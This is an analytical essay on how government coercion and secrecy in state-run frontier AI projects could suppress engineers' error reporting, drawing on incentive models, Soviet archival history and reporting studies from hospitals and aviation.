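# How coercion and secrecy in state AI programs would affect safety culture and error reporting

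## What a state AI project is and how error reporting works

A state AI project is frontier AI development that a government owns, directs or compels, including work inside private companies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private firms still build most of it, but the US and Chinese governments have been drawing closer to those firms. As they do, the people who do the work may lose the right to discuss it with outsiders, to refuse it or to leave. Engineers and researchers are usually the first to learn that something has gone wrong with a system, so it matters for safety whether losing these rights makes them less willing to report problems.

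### Four forms of state control

A government can control a company without seizing it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a continuum that runs from a right to see what a developer is doing, to a say over what it may release, to classified work inside the firm. Outright nationalization comes only if all of these fail, or after a crisis. Four arrangements along this continuum matter most for staff, and they run roughly from mild to severe.

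The mildest form is the secret contract, in which the company keeps its owners and managers, but some employees get security clearances and do part of their work in classified settings. For example, a June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary way for the government to test unreleased models through classified benchmarking. An engineer doing such work can still resign and join a competitor, but she risks prosecution if she shares what she learned in the classified work with an uncleared colleague, an outside safety researcher or a journalist.

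Under a compulsory order, the company can no longer simply decline. The main American law for such orders is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in it. The first lets the president make a firm fill a government order ahead of everyone else's. An AI company would supply the same product, only sooner. Agencies use this power regularly. The second lets the president make a firm accept a contract, and allocate its services and facilities on conditions that he sets. This power is largely untested, and its reach is unclear. A government might use it to demand a model without the usual contractual limits on use. It might also demand that the company retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions. The retraining demand is harder to defend in law, because a retrained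 model looks like a new product and the statute does not plainly require firms to make things they don't already sell.

Noncompliance carries criminal penalties, but a government may get compliance without issuing an order. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic, then apparently chose instead to designate the company a supply-chain risk, Lawfare reported. In Rozenshtein's view, the threat only had to be credible enough to change behavior. Individual employees may well respond the same way, adjusting their behavior to avoid a penalty that nobody has yet imposed.

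Compulsory orders bind the firm, not its employees, so an engineer who dislikes what an order requires can still quit. The Act's priority power expressly excludes employment contracts. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* noted in November 2026 that the law also gives the president no authority to change a private company's personnel.

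A merged national project makes quitting in protest much less useful. An engineer whose warning is ignored can take her skills and judgment to a rival while several firms compete, but after a merger the only employer in the country for that kind of work is the one she has just criticized. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) places such a merger at the extreme end of the spectrum of control, where the government centralizes development in a single project that it runs directly. The government might not need to buy the companies, because it could try to use the Defense Production Act to take up so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether that would work.

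The most severe arrangement controls staff directly, through sequestration, which separates them physically or legally from the outside world and other employers, and conscription, which forces them to do the work. China has adopted a partial version. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Beijing has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026, and now requires the spouses and children of certain executives to get permission even for short trips. Separate rules, in force since September, allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security". Political scientist Chong Ja Ian, interviewed by AFP in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warned that officials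 can define such offenses vaguely and change them easily.

The Chinese case also shows that the ordering is only rough. Beijing limits where AI staff may go but has not merged their employers. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has good reason not to merge them, because a blunt takeover could drive away the researchers the leading firms depend on.

### Coercion and secrecy

These arrangements vary in coercion and secrecy. Coercion means getting work or silence by threatening serious harm, such as prison, prosecution, loss of livelihood or a ban on leaving. Secrecy means rules that stop information about the work from reaching outsiders. A program can have either without the other, but governments often impose both together, which makes it easy to blame one for the effects of the other. The grid below sorts four historical programs by whether their people could refuse the work or quit, and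 by whether outsiders could learn about the work.

| | Open | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly free staff** | Apollo program | Manhattan Project |
| **Coerced staff** | White Sea–Baltic Canal | Soviet prison design bureaus |

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program make a fairly good comparison because they were similar in scale but very different in secrecy, although only the Manhattan Project took place during a world war. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) describe the Manhattan Project as classified and military-led and Apollo as public and civilian-led. They estimate that each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year.

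The examples in the bottom row are weaker. In the Soviet prison design bureaus, or *sharashkas*, arrested engineers such as the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev worked under guard on secret military projects. A coerced program that was also open is much harder to find. Prisoners dug the White Sea–Baltic Canal between 1931 and 1933, arrested engineers worked on its design, and the Soviet government celebrated the result in a book by well-known writers. But this publicity gave outsiders no chance to check the construction or count the dead. Coercion has seldom occurred without a good deal of secrecy, so evidence about the effect of coercion alone has to come mostly from comparing secret programs with each other, or from experiments.

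Real programs also mix these categories. The US Army posted drafted soldiers with technical training to the Manhattan Project. Nearly every secret program threatens to prosecute people who disclose its secrets, so it coerces them into silence even when they are free to quit.

### Safety culture

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention an organization gives to safety. The term comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and expanded on it in 1988, but left its meaning open until *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4. That report defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes nuclear plant safety an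 overriding priority and gives it the attention it deserves. By 2016 the IAEA had widened the wording from nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019). Other fields have their own definitions. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and finds that none is universal.

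INSAG-4 divides safety culture into a framework, which managers build, and the response of the staff who work within it. A government that takes over a project changes the framework first, which would put several of the practices INSAG-4 recommends at risk. Managers are supposed to treat an error mainly as experience from which others can learn, and to encourage people to report faults in their own work. They may punish gross negligence or repeated failure, but not in a way that would "encourage the concealment of errors". Coercion endangers that balance. Secrecy is an obstacle to two other practices that INSAG-4 recommends, calling in experts from outside the organization and exchanging safety information between countries.

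All this is expert judgment about good practice. The group explained that it wrote in the present tense about conditions it hoped to promote, so INSAG-4 is not evidence that plants actually worked this way. It expected every organization to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it told readers to look for tangible signs. Error reporting is one of the more useful signs because it leaves a record.

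### From error to correction

An error is useful only if people notice it, record it, tell someone, pass the report upward, act on it and share the lesson. These six steps make up the reporting chain. An invented example, based on a real test, shows how much can go wrong in these steps.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the real test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It examined whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts with its safeguards off, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Now suppose that a state AI project runs the same test, but somebody has left in a five-hour time limit from an older, easier one. Every run stops too early, so the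 model scores zero out of 12 instead of 12 out of 12. Managers clear it for wider use, and a few weeks later an engineer opens the logs.

First she has to notice the problem. The model was still making progress when each run ended, but that looks wrong only to someone who knows what the test was for and how long such an attack can take. She may not know either, because compartmentalization, which is secrecy inside a program, limits each person to the information their task requires. Then she has to record what she found, with the run numbers and the faulty setting, so that the finding doesn't depend on her memory or on her staying in the job. The same record will help anyone who wants to find out who left the limit in, and that may have been her.

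She must then tell someone, most likely her team leader, who must pass the news up to people who have already relied on the result and perhaps assured a minister that the model was harmless. Hastings-Woodhouse stresses this step because technical teams will know about a danger before the leadership does, and proposes that they report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. None of these triggers would catch the five-hour limit. The scheduled reports would repeat the false score, and the condition for a capability report would not be met because the test had found no capability. The correction depends on a person choosing to speak, so the proposal's other parts matter here. These are a dissent channel, which is an official route for staff to object and get an answer, and protection for whistleblowers, who disclose danger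 outside the normal line of management.

Secrecy does not have to slow reports on their way up to senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a classified American system for urgent warnings that dates from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any government official could write a CRITIC message, but the system still relied on someone choosing to write one.

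In the example, acting means withdrawing the clearance, restricting the model and rerunning the test without the limit. Sharing the lesson means warning every other team that copied the test setup, including teams in other companies and countries. Secrecy does the most harm at this step, because the people who most need the warning may not be allowed to receive it.

The real test also had a setup error, which gave the model a head start, and the public learned of it along with the result. So a government body can report its own mistakes openly. But this error was much easier to admit than the five-hour limit would be, because it made the model look more capable than it had proved to be, and admitting it embarrassed nobody who had called the model safe.

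Because the steps happen in sequence, their chances of success multiply. If each of the six steps succeeds nine times in ten once the step before it has succeeded, about 53 percent of errors pass through all six and are corrected. If fear cuts the telling step to three in ten and the other five stay the same, the figure drops to about 18 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a project with excellent logs and conscientious leaders could still correct few of its errors if people are afraid to report them.

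### Why error counts mislead

The number of errors staff report is an unreliable way to judge a project, because it depends on both how many errors occur and what share of them people report. Suppose one laboratory has 100 errors a year and its staff report 20 percent of them, while another has 40 errors and its staff report 75 percent. Staff file 20 reports at the first and 30 at the second, so the second looks worse if judged by reports. Yet it has fewer errors, and only 10 of them go unreported, compared with 80 at the first.

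INSAG-4 counts it as a good sign when staff begin to report even errors with no apparent consequences, which would raise the total. A paragraph later, it lists the number and severity of significant events among its safety indicators, where a lower figure is better. Both can be right, because minor errors are easy to keep quiet and serious accidents are usually harder to hide, at least from people on the site. A falling count of minor reports after a government takes control could therefore mean that staff are working more carefully or that they are more afraid to report errors.

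Distinguishing between few errors and few reported errors requires a second source of information. Auditors can search for errors independently and compare what they find with what staff reported. Managers can plant harmless faults and count how many staff report. It also helps to know whether the person who made an error reported it before an inspector found it. A secret program can do all of this internally, but outsiders will rarely see the results, and for most historical programs nobody collected such figures.

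The case therefore rests on several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Incentive theory, which models how people respond to rewards and penalties, can predict whether reporting rises or falls when bad news is punished, but not reliably by how much. Experiments can establish cause because researchers decide who faces the penalty, but they can't use penalties as severe as prison. Natural experiments, which draw comparisons from a change in rules or circumstances, involve real stakes, but it is often unclear what else changed. Surveys and inspections of military and nuclear workplaces reach people who already live with secrecy and discipline, but they depend on what those people will admit.

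Historical cases include conditions too severe to reproduce in an experiment. Prison laboratories show what scientists produced under extreme threat, but that threat was combined with secrecy, and the evidence comes largely from survivors' accounts. Accident records from closed sites can show where reporting failed, but they leave out most of the errors that somebody caught in time. Secret programs whose staff were not prisoners come closest to isolating the effects of secrecy, and their treatment of dissenters shows the consequences of speaking up. Secret military programs that kept reporting their errors deserve particular weight, because even one shows that secrecy does not always stop people from speaking up. The conduct of today's AI developers is the most directly relevant evidence, but it covers only a few years, and no government has yet merged its frontier developers into a single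 project.

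## What incentive theory predicts when bad news is punished or hidden

An engineer who finds an error can report it or keep quiet, and either choice may harm her. Economists study such choices by comparing the possible harms, and even a very simple comparison gives a reason to expect coercion and secrecy to do more damage together than apart.

### One worker's choice

Let r be the penalty for reporting an error, such as a reprimand or the blame for a delay. Let h be the penalty for hiding it, and q the chance that someone discovers the hidden error. An engineer who cares only about penalties reports the error when r is less than q times h.

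Suppose the penalty for reporting an error (r) is 1, the penalty for being caught hiding it (h) is 10, and the chance of being caught (q) is 0.4. The expected penalty for hiding the error is 4, so a staff member who wants to minimize her penalty reports it. Secrecy reduces the number of people who might find the error. If it cuts q to 0.05, the expected penalty for hiding falls to 0.5 and she keeps quiet. Coercion increases the penalty for reporting. If it raises r to 8 while q stays at 0.4, she also keeps quiet.

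| | r | q | Average cost of hiding if h is 10 | Choice | h needed for her to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | Reports | Above 2.5 |
| **Secrecy** | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Hides | Above 20 |
| **Coercion** | 8 | 0.4 | 4 | Hides | Above 20 |
| **Both** | 8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Hides | Above 160 |

The last column is r divided by q. Secrecy or coercion alone makes the necessary penalty eight times larger, and together they make it 64 times larger. The inputs are invented, but the effects would multiply whatever the inputs were. The necessary penalty can exceed the worst thing the government can do to her. If that counts as 100, the government can't frighten her into reporting when secrecy and coercion are combined.

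An amnesty, which sets r to zero, restores reporting in every row, because hiding always carries some risk. But it removes only the official penalty. If she still faces a penalty of 0.6 from resentful colleagues or a stalled career, she will report when q is 0.4 but not when it is 0.05. An amnesty is therefore less reliable in a secret program.

The example assumes that coercion raises r and leaves h unchanged. A harsh government might raise both, and if it multiplied them by the same number, her choice would not change. But h may be hard to raise in practice. In *Secrecy and State Capacity*, economic historian Harrison (2017) describes Communist Party records on Soviet managers who lied about meeting their production plans between the 1940s and the 1960s. Penalties could be severe, and in some periods included death. Yet of the 69 cases for which he tabulates the outcome, 54 ended in nothing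 worse than reassignment, and only 10 went to the state prosecutor. Harrison explains that the party was short of competent people and needed to keep the ones it had. A state AI project would have the same difficulty punishing its best researchers, who would know they were hard to replace.

### What threats do to effort and care

Governments and employers use threats partly because threats can make people work. Chwe's *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (1990) showed that threatening pain can be a rational way to get effort from someone, and that the pain falls on people with bad alternatives. Chwe used this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults.

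In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), the employer can make those alternatives worse. He can see whether a project succeeds but not how hard the worker tries. The worker has no savings to forfeit, so he can pay her or punish her but can't fine her. He also chooses an amount of "guns", which stand for guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favor him and anything else that makes it painful to refuse the job. If the worker refuses, she gets what she could earn elsewhere minus the harm from the guns. If she accepts, she chooses an effort level, *a*, which is also her chance of success. The burden of that effort is *c*(*a*), and each additional unit of effort adds more to it than the last.

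The employer's best contract pays a wage, *w*, after success and inflicts a punishment, *p*, after failure. The worker raises her effort, *a*, until its marginal cost, *c*′(*a*), equals the difference to her between success and failure, *w* + *p*. Coercion lets the employer pay less for each success, which saves him more when the worker tries harder because she succeeds more often. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore find that coercion raises effort, though it reduces the combined welfare of the employer and the worker.

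So we should expect coerced staff to work. But the employer in this model sees every failure himself. In a laboratory, the person who ran a test may be the only one who knows that it failed, and she then gains *w* + *p* by calling it a success. Since *c*′(*a*) rises with effort, an employer who wants more work has to increase that gain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not study false reports, but their condition implies that workers who are driven harder have more reason to lie about results. An employer who understood this would reduce the rewards and punishments and accept less effort.

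Threats may also produce effort when a task needs care. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguished tasks that mainly need effort from tasks that mainly need care, and argued that pain is a better incentive for effort than for care. One reason is that emotions such as anger raise physiological arousal, which helps with physical tasks but not with mental ones. Fenoaltea found the expected pattern in the silver mines of colonial Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, where forced laborers carried and ground the ore while free, skilled pickmen worked at the seam.

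Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern without appealing to psychology. If a worker becomes more valuable in her present job but not elsewhere, her employer has a reason to coerce her more. She therefore avoids learning skills that are useful only there, and may even want to sabotage the equipment. Knowing the quirks of one project's testing setup, such as a leftover time limit, is a skill of this kind. A calmer workplace would help if Fenoaltea is right, but on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's account, staff would also need some assurance that they will not lose their freedom by becoming indispensable.

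Both accounts come from plantations and mines, which are very different from software laboratories. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their model applies most directly to coercion by private employers. Many AI researchers also have savings, which the workers in the model lack. I put more weight on a simpler prediction about who can be coerced.

 

*The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) describes a model in which able people know they have good alternatives and run away from anyone who coerces them.

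A government that wanted to coerce frontier AI researchers would therefore first have to take away their alternatives, by banning travel or merging their employers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that this could sharply reduce the value of leaving. In the model, that value is the free-market wage minus γ/(1 − γ) times the typical level of coercion, where γ is the chance that someone who escapes ends up with another coercive employer. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the amount subtracted rises from one to nine times the level of coercion.

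### Why power makes reassurance less believable

A leader whose staff can't leave has more power over them but less reason to believe what they say. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (2012, first published 1998) points out that a dictator can't use force or money to find out whether his people genuinely worship him. Subjects who fear him have good reason to pretend. Wintrobe (2001) describes the dilemma as every dictator's insecurity about how much support he really has, and argues that repression alone is therefore not enough to keep him in power.

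The same problem affects a director who asks whether an AI model is safe. Suppose that 100 teams test models, and that 80 find nothing wrong while 20 have serious doubts. If 18 of the 20 speak up, the director hears 82 reassurances, of which 80 (98 percent) are sincere. If only two speak up because the rest are afraid, he hears 98 reassurances, of which 80 (82 percent) are sincere. He knew before asking that 80 percent of teams had no doubts, so in the second case he learns almost nothing from a reassurance.

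Political scientists dispute how much this ignorance hurts a ruler. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) presents a model in which repression hides the ruler's unpopularity from the opposition as well as from him, so his opponents may not know when to strike. A project director benefits much less from ignorance. Secrecy may keep a flaw from an enemy who would exploit it, but an undetected flaw can cause an accident on its own.

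Fear can also influence who becomes a manager. In 2011 the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled a dictator choosing a deputy. A competent deputy switches sides sooner because he is better at recognizing when the dictator is weak, so an insecure dictator prefers someone loyal and less able. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that dictators end up in an "informational vacuum" almost as a rule. Sonin was more modest in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), calling the 2011 work a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is of little use for precise forecasts. The director of an AI project would seldom fear a coup, but he might fear a deputy competent enough to see that a safety test the director approved was worthless.

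Harrison partly tests both theories using the files of the KGB, the Soviet security police, in Lithuania. In 1972 its office in Panevėžys listed 79 people who held senior posts despite compromising evidence against them. Of the 128 items of evidence, only three concerned suspicious things these people had recently chosen to do. Most of the rest concerned matters such as family background or wartime conduct. Harrison takes this as support for Wintrobe, because the KGB had no direct way to measure loyalty and relied on poor substitutes.

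The evidence that the KGB held back abler people is weaker. Ten people it refused clearance averaged 14.2 years of education, compared with 13.3 for six people it cleared despite compromising evidence. That fits Egorov and Sonin's model, but the groups are tiny and education is a rough measure of ability. The ten also had five reports of recent suspicious behavior against them, so the KGB may simply have been reacting to that behavior. Harrison concludes only that the system "possibly" kept out competent people. He adds that the Soviet economy had little use for exceptional talent, which would have limited the damage. Frontier AI depends much more on such talent.

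### How secrecy can leave leaders uninformed

Leaders can lose track of the facts even when nobody is afraid to tell them. Harrison treats secrecy as a ruler's choice, with benefits and drawbacks. It frees him from lobbying and scrutiny, and lets him reserve sensitive work for people he trusts. But it slows business down, gives officials cover for abuses, and withholds information from people who need it. Harrison compares this tradeoff to computer security, where a safer system is usually harder to use.

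Harrison's later book, *Secret Leviathan*, argues that a little secrecy increases a state's capacity to get things done, while more secrecy reduces it. A ruler may still choose more secrecy than is efficient because it protects his own position. Åslund (2023), reviewing the book, accepts that heavy secrecy is harmful but doubts that light secrecy helps. He points to the Nordic countries, which have been unusually open since the 18th century and have very capable governments. This is a fair objection to a general rule, but it doesn't show that an AI developer would be safer if it published everything that thieves or foreign militaries might want.

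Secrecy was a heavy burden on the Soviet government. About a third of the KGB management files that Harrison studied in Lithuania existed to keep track of other secret papers, though he cautions that other offices may have been different. Secrecy also led ministries to withhold information from each other. Harrison recounts in *Secret Leviathan* that in 1948 the Finance Ministry asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards the budget had to support. The Interior Ministry refused because too many finance and bank staff would see the figures.

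The Soviet defense budget is the most striking case. The government claimed to have spent 17.1 billion rubles in 1980, while the CIA estimated 94 billion. The false figure was meant for foreigners, but when Mikhail Gorbachev decided in 1986 to publish the true one, his officials could not work it out. Weapons looked far cheaper than they were because of hidden subsidies, which nobody could quickly trace in full. Harrison concludes that Soviet leaders had been "flying blind" on military spending for decades.

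Officials had kept up a false account for outsiders for so long that the government itself no longer had a true one. Fear of reporting an error played little part in this. Something similar could happen in an AI project that described a model one way to the public and another way in restricted files, if most of its staff could read only the public version.

### Losses on the way up

An accurate report still has to pass through several managers. If three managers each pass on bad news with probability 0.8, then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent of it, reaches the top of the organization. If the probability falls to 0.5, only 12.5 percent does. A 38 percent drop in how often each manager passes on bad news therefore cuts the amount that reaches the top by about 76 percent.

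Each manager faces much the same choice as the engineer, with his own r, q and h. The penalty for reporting may rise with rank, because a senior manager is more likely to have promised a minister that the system works. Secrecy can make his silence safer too, if he is the only link between the engineers and the people above him.

If each manager passes on half the reports he receives, cutting the chain from three managers to two doubles the number that reach the top. Suppose instead that the project keeps all three but lets the engineer also write to an independent office, where one official passes on half of what he receives. At least one copy then reaches the top 56 percent of the time, assuming the two routes fail independently. If the official fears the same boss as the managers, the second route adds less.

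### What the models leave out

Many engineers report faults because they take pride in their work, love their country or worry about who might get hurt. Let b be the value the engineer places on doing the right thing. She now reports if b is greater than r − qh. If h is 10, b must exceed 0.5 under secrecy, 4 under coercion and 7.5 under both.

A modest sense of duty is enough to overcome secrecy but not coercion, even though the two looked equally harmful in the table, where each required a penalty above 20. This difference holds fairly generally. At worst, secrecy removes all risk of discovery, and then the sense of duty, b, only has to exceed the ordinary penalty for reporting, which is 1 here. Coercion can keep raising that penalty. Theory therefore gives some reason to expect more candor from a secret program with free, committed staff than from a coerced one.

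But compartmentalization may lower b, because it is harder to care about the consequences of work whose purpose you don't know. Patriotism can raise or lower b. An engineer may report a flaw because the country depends on the system, or keep quiet because a delay would help the enemy.

Threats can also increase reporting if they apply to concealment and not to honest reporting. With r at 1 and q at 0.05, raising h from 10 to 30 makes the engineer report. Even a harsh program can get reports if hidden errors soon come to light. With r at 8 and q at 0.9, h needs to be only about 9. A prison laboratory that designed aircraft might be close to this case, since test flights expose many faults. Fear can even push bad news upward, as it did when Soviet camp officials responded to a harsh 1947 secrets law by involving their superiors in their problems. An AI model that behaves well in tests and badly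 a year later is a harder case, because q may stay low for a long time.

This assumes that the engineer has already noticed the error. If she can choose whether to look, threats against concealment may backfire. Suppose the penalty for having missed an error is only 3, because she can plead ignorance. If there is an error and q is 0.4, her expected penalty for not looking is 1.2. When r is 1, she is slightly better off looking and reporting. When r is 8, her expected penalty after finding the error is 4 if she hides it and 8 if she reports it, so she is better off not opening the logs. If the government then raises h to 25, she would report any error she found and take the penalty of 8, which gives her even more reason not to look.

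## Experiments and natural experiments on punishment, secrecy and reporting

The evidence on whether people behave as these models predict comes from settings milder or more unusual than a secret AI laboratory, including hospital wards, air traffic control, Chinese provincial government and Soviet labor camps.

### Reluctance without a threat

People dislike passing on bad news even when nobody will punish them for it. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, students learned that another participant should phone home for either good or bad news, and they passed on the good news more fully. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out other reasons for silence, such as a personal connection to the message or an obvious reward or punishment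 for delivering it.

Those students had little at stake, but the effect has also appeared outside the laboratory. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. Except in Madrid, finders returned fewer cards when the message was bad news for the recipient, but only if the news was important. They didn't know the recipient, so they had little reason to fear blame. The study's weakness is that nobody could ask people why they had kept the cards.

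Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, studied what worries people when they have news to deliver. Students at a small American college imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend then asked about it. Among the 309 students whose answers Dibble analyzed, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did, with standardized coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12. The gap was much smaller for how likely students said they were to share the score, with coefficients of −0.29 and −0.15.

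Unlike the students, an engineer with bad news about an AI model may have caused the problem herself, and she is telling a superior rather than a friend. The students also only imagined what they would do. But if people hesitate this much when they have done nothing wrong, an amnesty is unlikely to remove all of an engineer's reluctance.

### What fear does to reports at work

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected better-led hospital units to have fewer medication errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals over six months. Investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units and managers.

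The units that rated their nurse managers more highly had more detected errors. Across the eight units, the rank correlation between detected errors and the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. The detected error rates varied tenfold, from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal their errors.

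Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that also appeared in the charts. This supports her interpretation, because if units with good managers had simply made more mistakes, the correlation for charted errors should have been stronger. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit.

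However, the study covered only eight units, and Edmondson could not fully separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed. The correlation was also not significant for the survey question closest to punishment, which asked whether mistakes were held against people. The study is better evidence that the local manager affects reporting than that any particular penalty does. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson attributes the differences to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than to whole hospitals. Some teams in a state AI project might therefore discuss errors openly while others under the same rules are afraid to, although a team leader can do little to protect someone from prosecution.

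Punishment can also change what a report contains. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) followed an anonymous organization for two years. It had 1,400 employees, 400 of whom directly operated a safety-critical process. At first, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who responded with reprimands or extra training. About six months in, the organization let them report confidentially to a safety staff of fellow operators.

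The number of reports rose after the change, as the models would predict. But operators had already been confessing to errors before it. They knew that colleagues would probably discover and report their errors, which could bring worse consequences, so they confessed quickly and said as little as possible. One admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and added that the line manager had encouraged this. It let the manager close the case and the operator avoid harder questions. After the change, investigation reports described more of the causes behind each incident.

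In the interviews, operators said they had become more willing to report mainly because they could now make a difference, and secondly because they were less afraid. This is a useful correction to a model built on penalties, but the evidence is fairly weak. Dekker and Laursen published no report counts, worked closely with the new safety staff and had no comparison group. People may also find it easier to say that they want to help than that they were afraid.

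In an AI project, a full log of reported errors could still be nearly useless. In the invented example of the faulty time limit, an engineer might report that she "used the wrong setting" and promise to take more care. Her manager would have a report, but nobody would learn that other teams had copied the same setup.

### Legal protection in aviation

Denmark provides the best evidence on what happens when a government removes penalties for reporting. Before the change, Danish authorities could release pilots' safety reports to the press and use them in prosecutions. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level.

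So openness toward outsiders can reduce reporting if it exposes the people who report. A state AI project could use secrecy to protect them, as long as it did not also keep their findings from people who could act on them.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that the Danish parliament changed the law in 2001 to require pilots, controllers and other licensed staff to report safety incidents, and to protect them from prosecution and discipline for any incident they report within 72 hours. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity without permission is an offense, and so is failing to report.

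Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of a new reporting system, compared with 15 the year before, according to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). That 65-fold increase is misleading because the new system covered many more kinds of events. Reports of losses of separation alone, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose roughly threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number of such losses did not change, controllers had previously reported at most 30 to 38 percent of them.

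Pilots' reports rose less, by more than 75 percent according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Part of this increase may have been a recovery from the damage done in 1997. If pilots' reports had also halved and were still at that level in 2001, a 75 percent increase would have brought them to only about 88 percent of the 1996 figure.

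The main weakness is that several things changed at once. The law gave reporters immunity and confidentiality, but it also threatened to fine people who stayed silent. In the model's terms, it lowered r and raised h. The Danish air traffic service also briefed its controllers, set up a new investigation department and told reporters what it had found, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from immunity alone. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, blamed poor reporting in most member states on the lack of legal protection. This is some evidence that protection matters, but it was an official's explanation, and the countries differed in many other ways.

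Errors in aviation are also easy to discover. When two aircraft come too close, the pilots may notice, and radar and voice recordings preserve the evidence. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps her immunity only if she reports it too. An engineer who is the only person to have read a classified test log faces no such pressure, so the same law would probably work less well in her laboratory.

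The Danish system also offers some evidence about what happens after a report. The reports revealed a problem with runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. The regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002 and found that the problem mainly involved leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout. Reported incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine in 2006. The fall could mean that pilots had become less willing to report, but the whole system received about 308 reports a month up to March 2007, much the same as in 2002. The campaign may well have helped, though there was no similar group of pilots outside it for comparison.

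The United States protects reporters differently, by keeping their reports away from the regulator. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, then started a reporting program, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

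Dekker and Laursen say NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 30,000 reports a year, and they credit much of its success to its independence from regulators and employers. NASA is a government agency, so a state can receive honest reports about its own systems if the recipient has no power to punish. But the number of reports does not show how many errors remain hidden, and people who want protection from a penalty have an extra reason to file. The system is also better at spreading warnings than at getting anyone to act on them. Its analysts often have time only to pass on individual stories, and checking whether anything changed is largely outside their remit.

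### When officials can hide the count

A safety target can also penalize officials for reporting bad news. In 2004 China gave each province "death ceilings", limits on accidental deaths. Exceeding them would harm officials' chances of promotion. In a 2017 study, the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the ceilings with the deaths that provinces reported. The reported figures clustered just below the ceilings, and the number of provinces dropped sharply just above them. This pattern suggests manipulation, because honest counts would rarely produce it.

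Some of the improvement may have been real, because a province close to its limit could have closed dangerous mines for the rest of the year. Fisman and Wang also found larger declines where municipal officials had safety incentives of their own. Their data indicate that officials probably manipulated the figures near the limit, but don't measure how many deaths went unreported.

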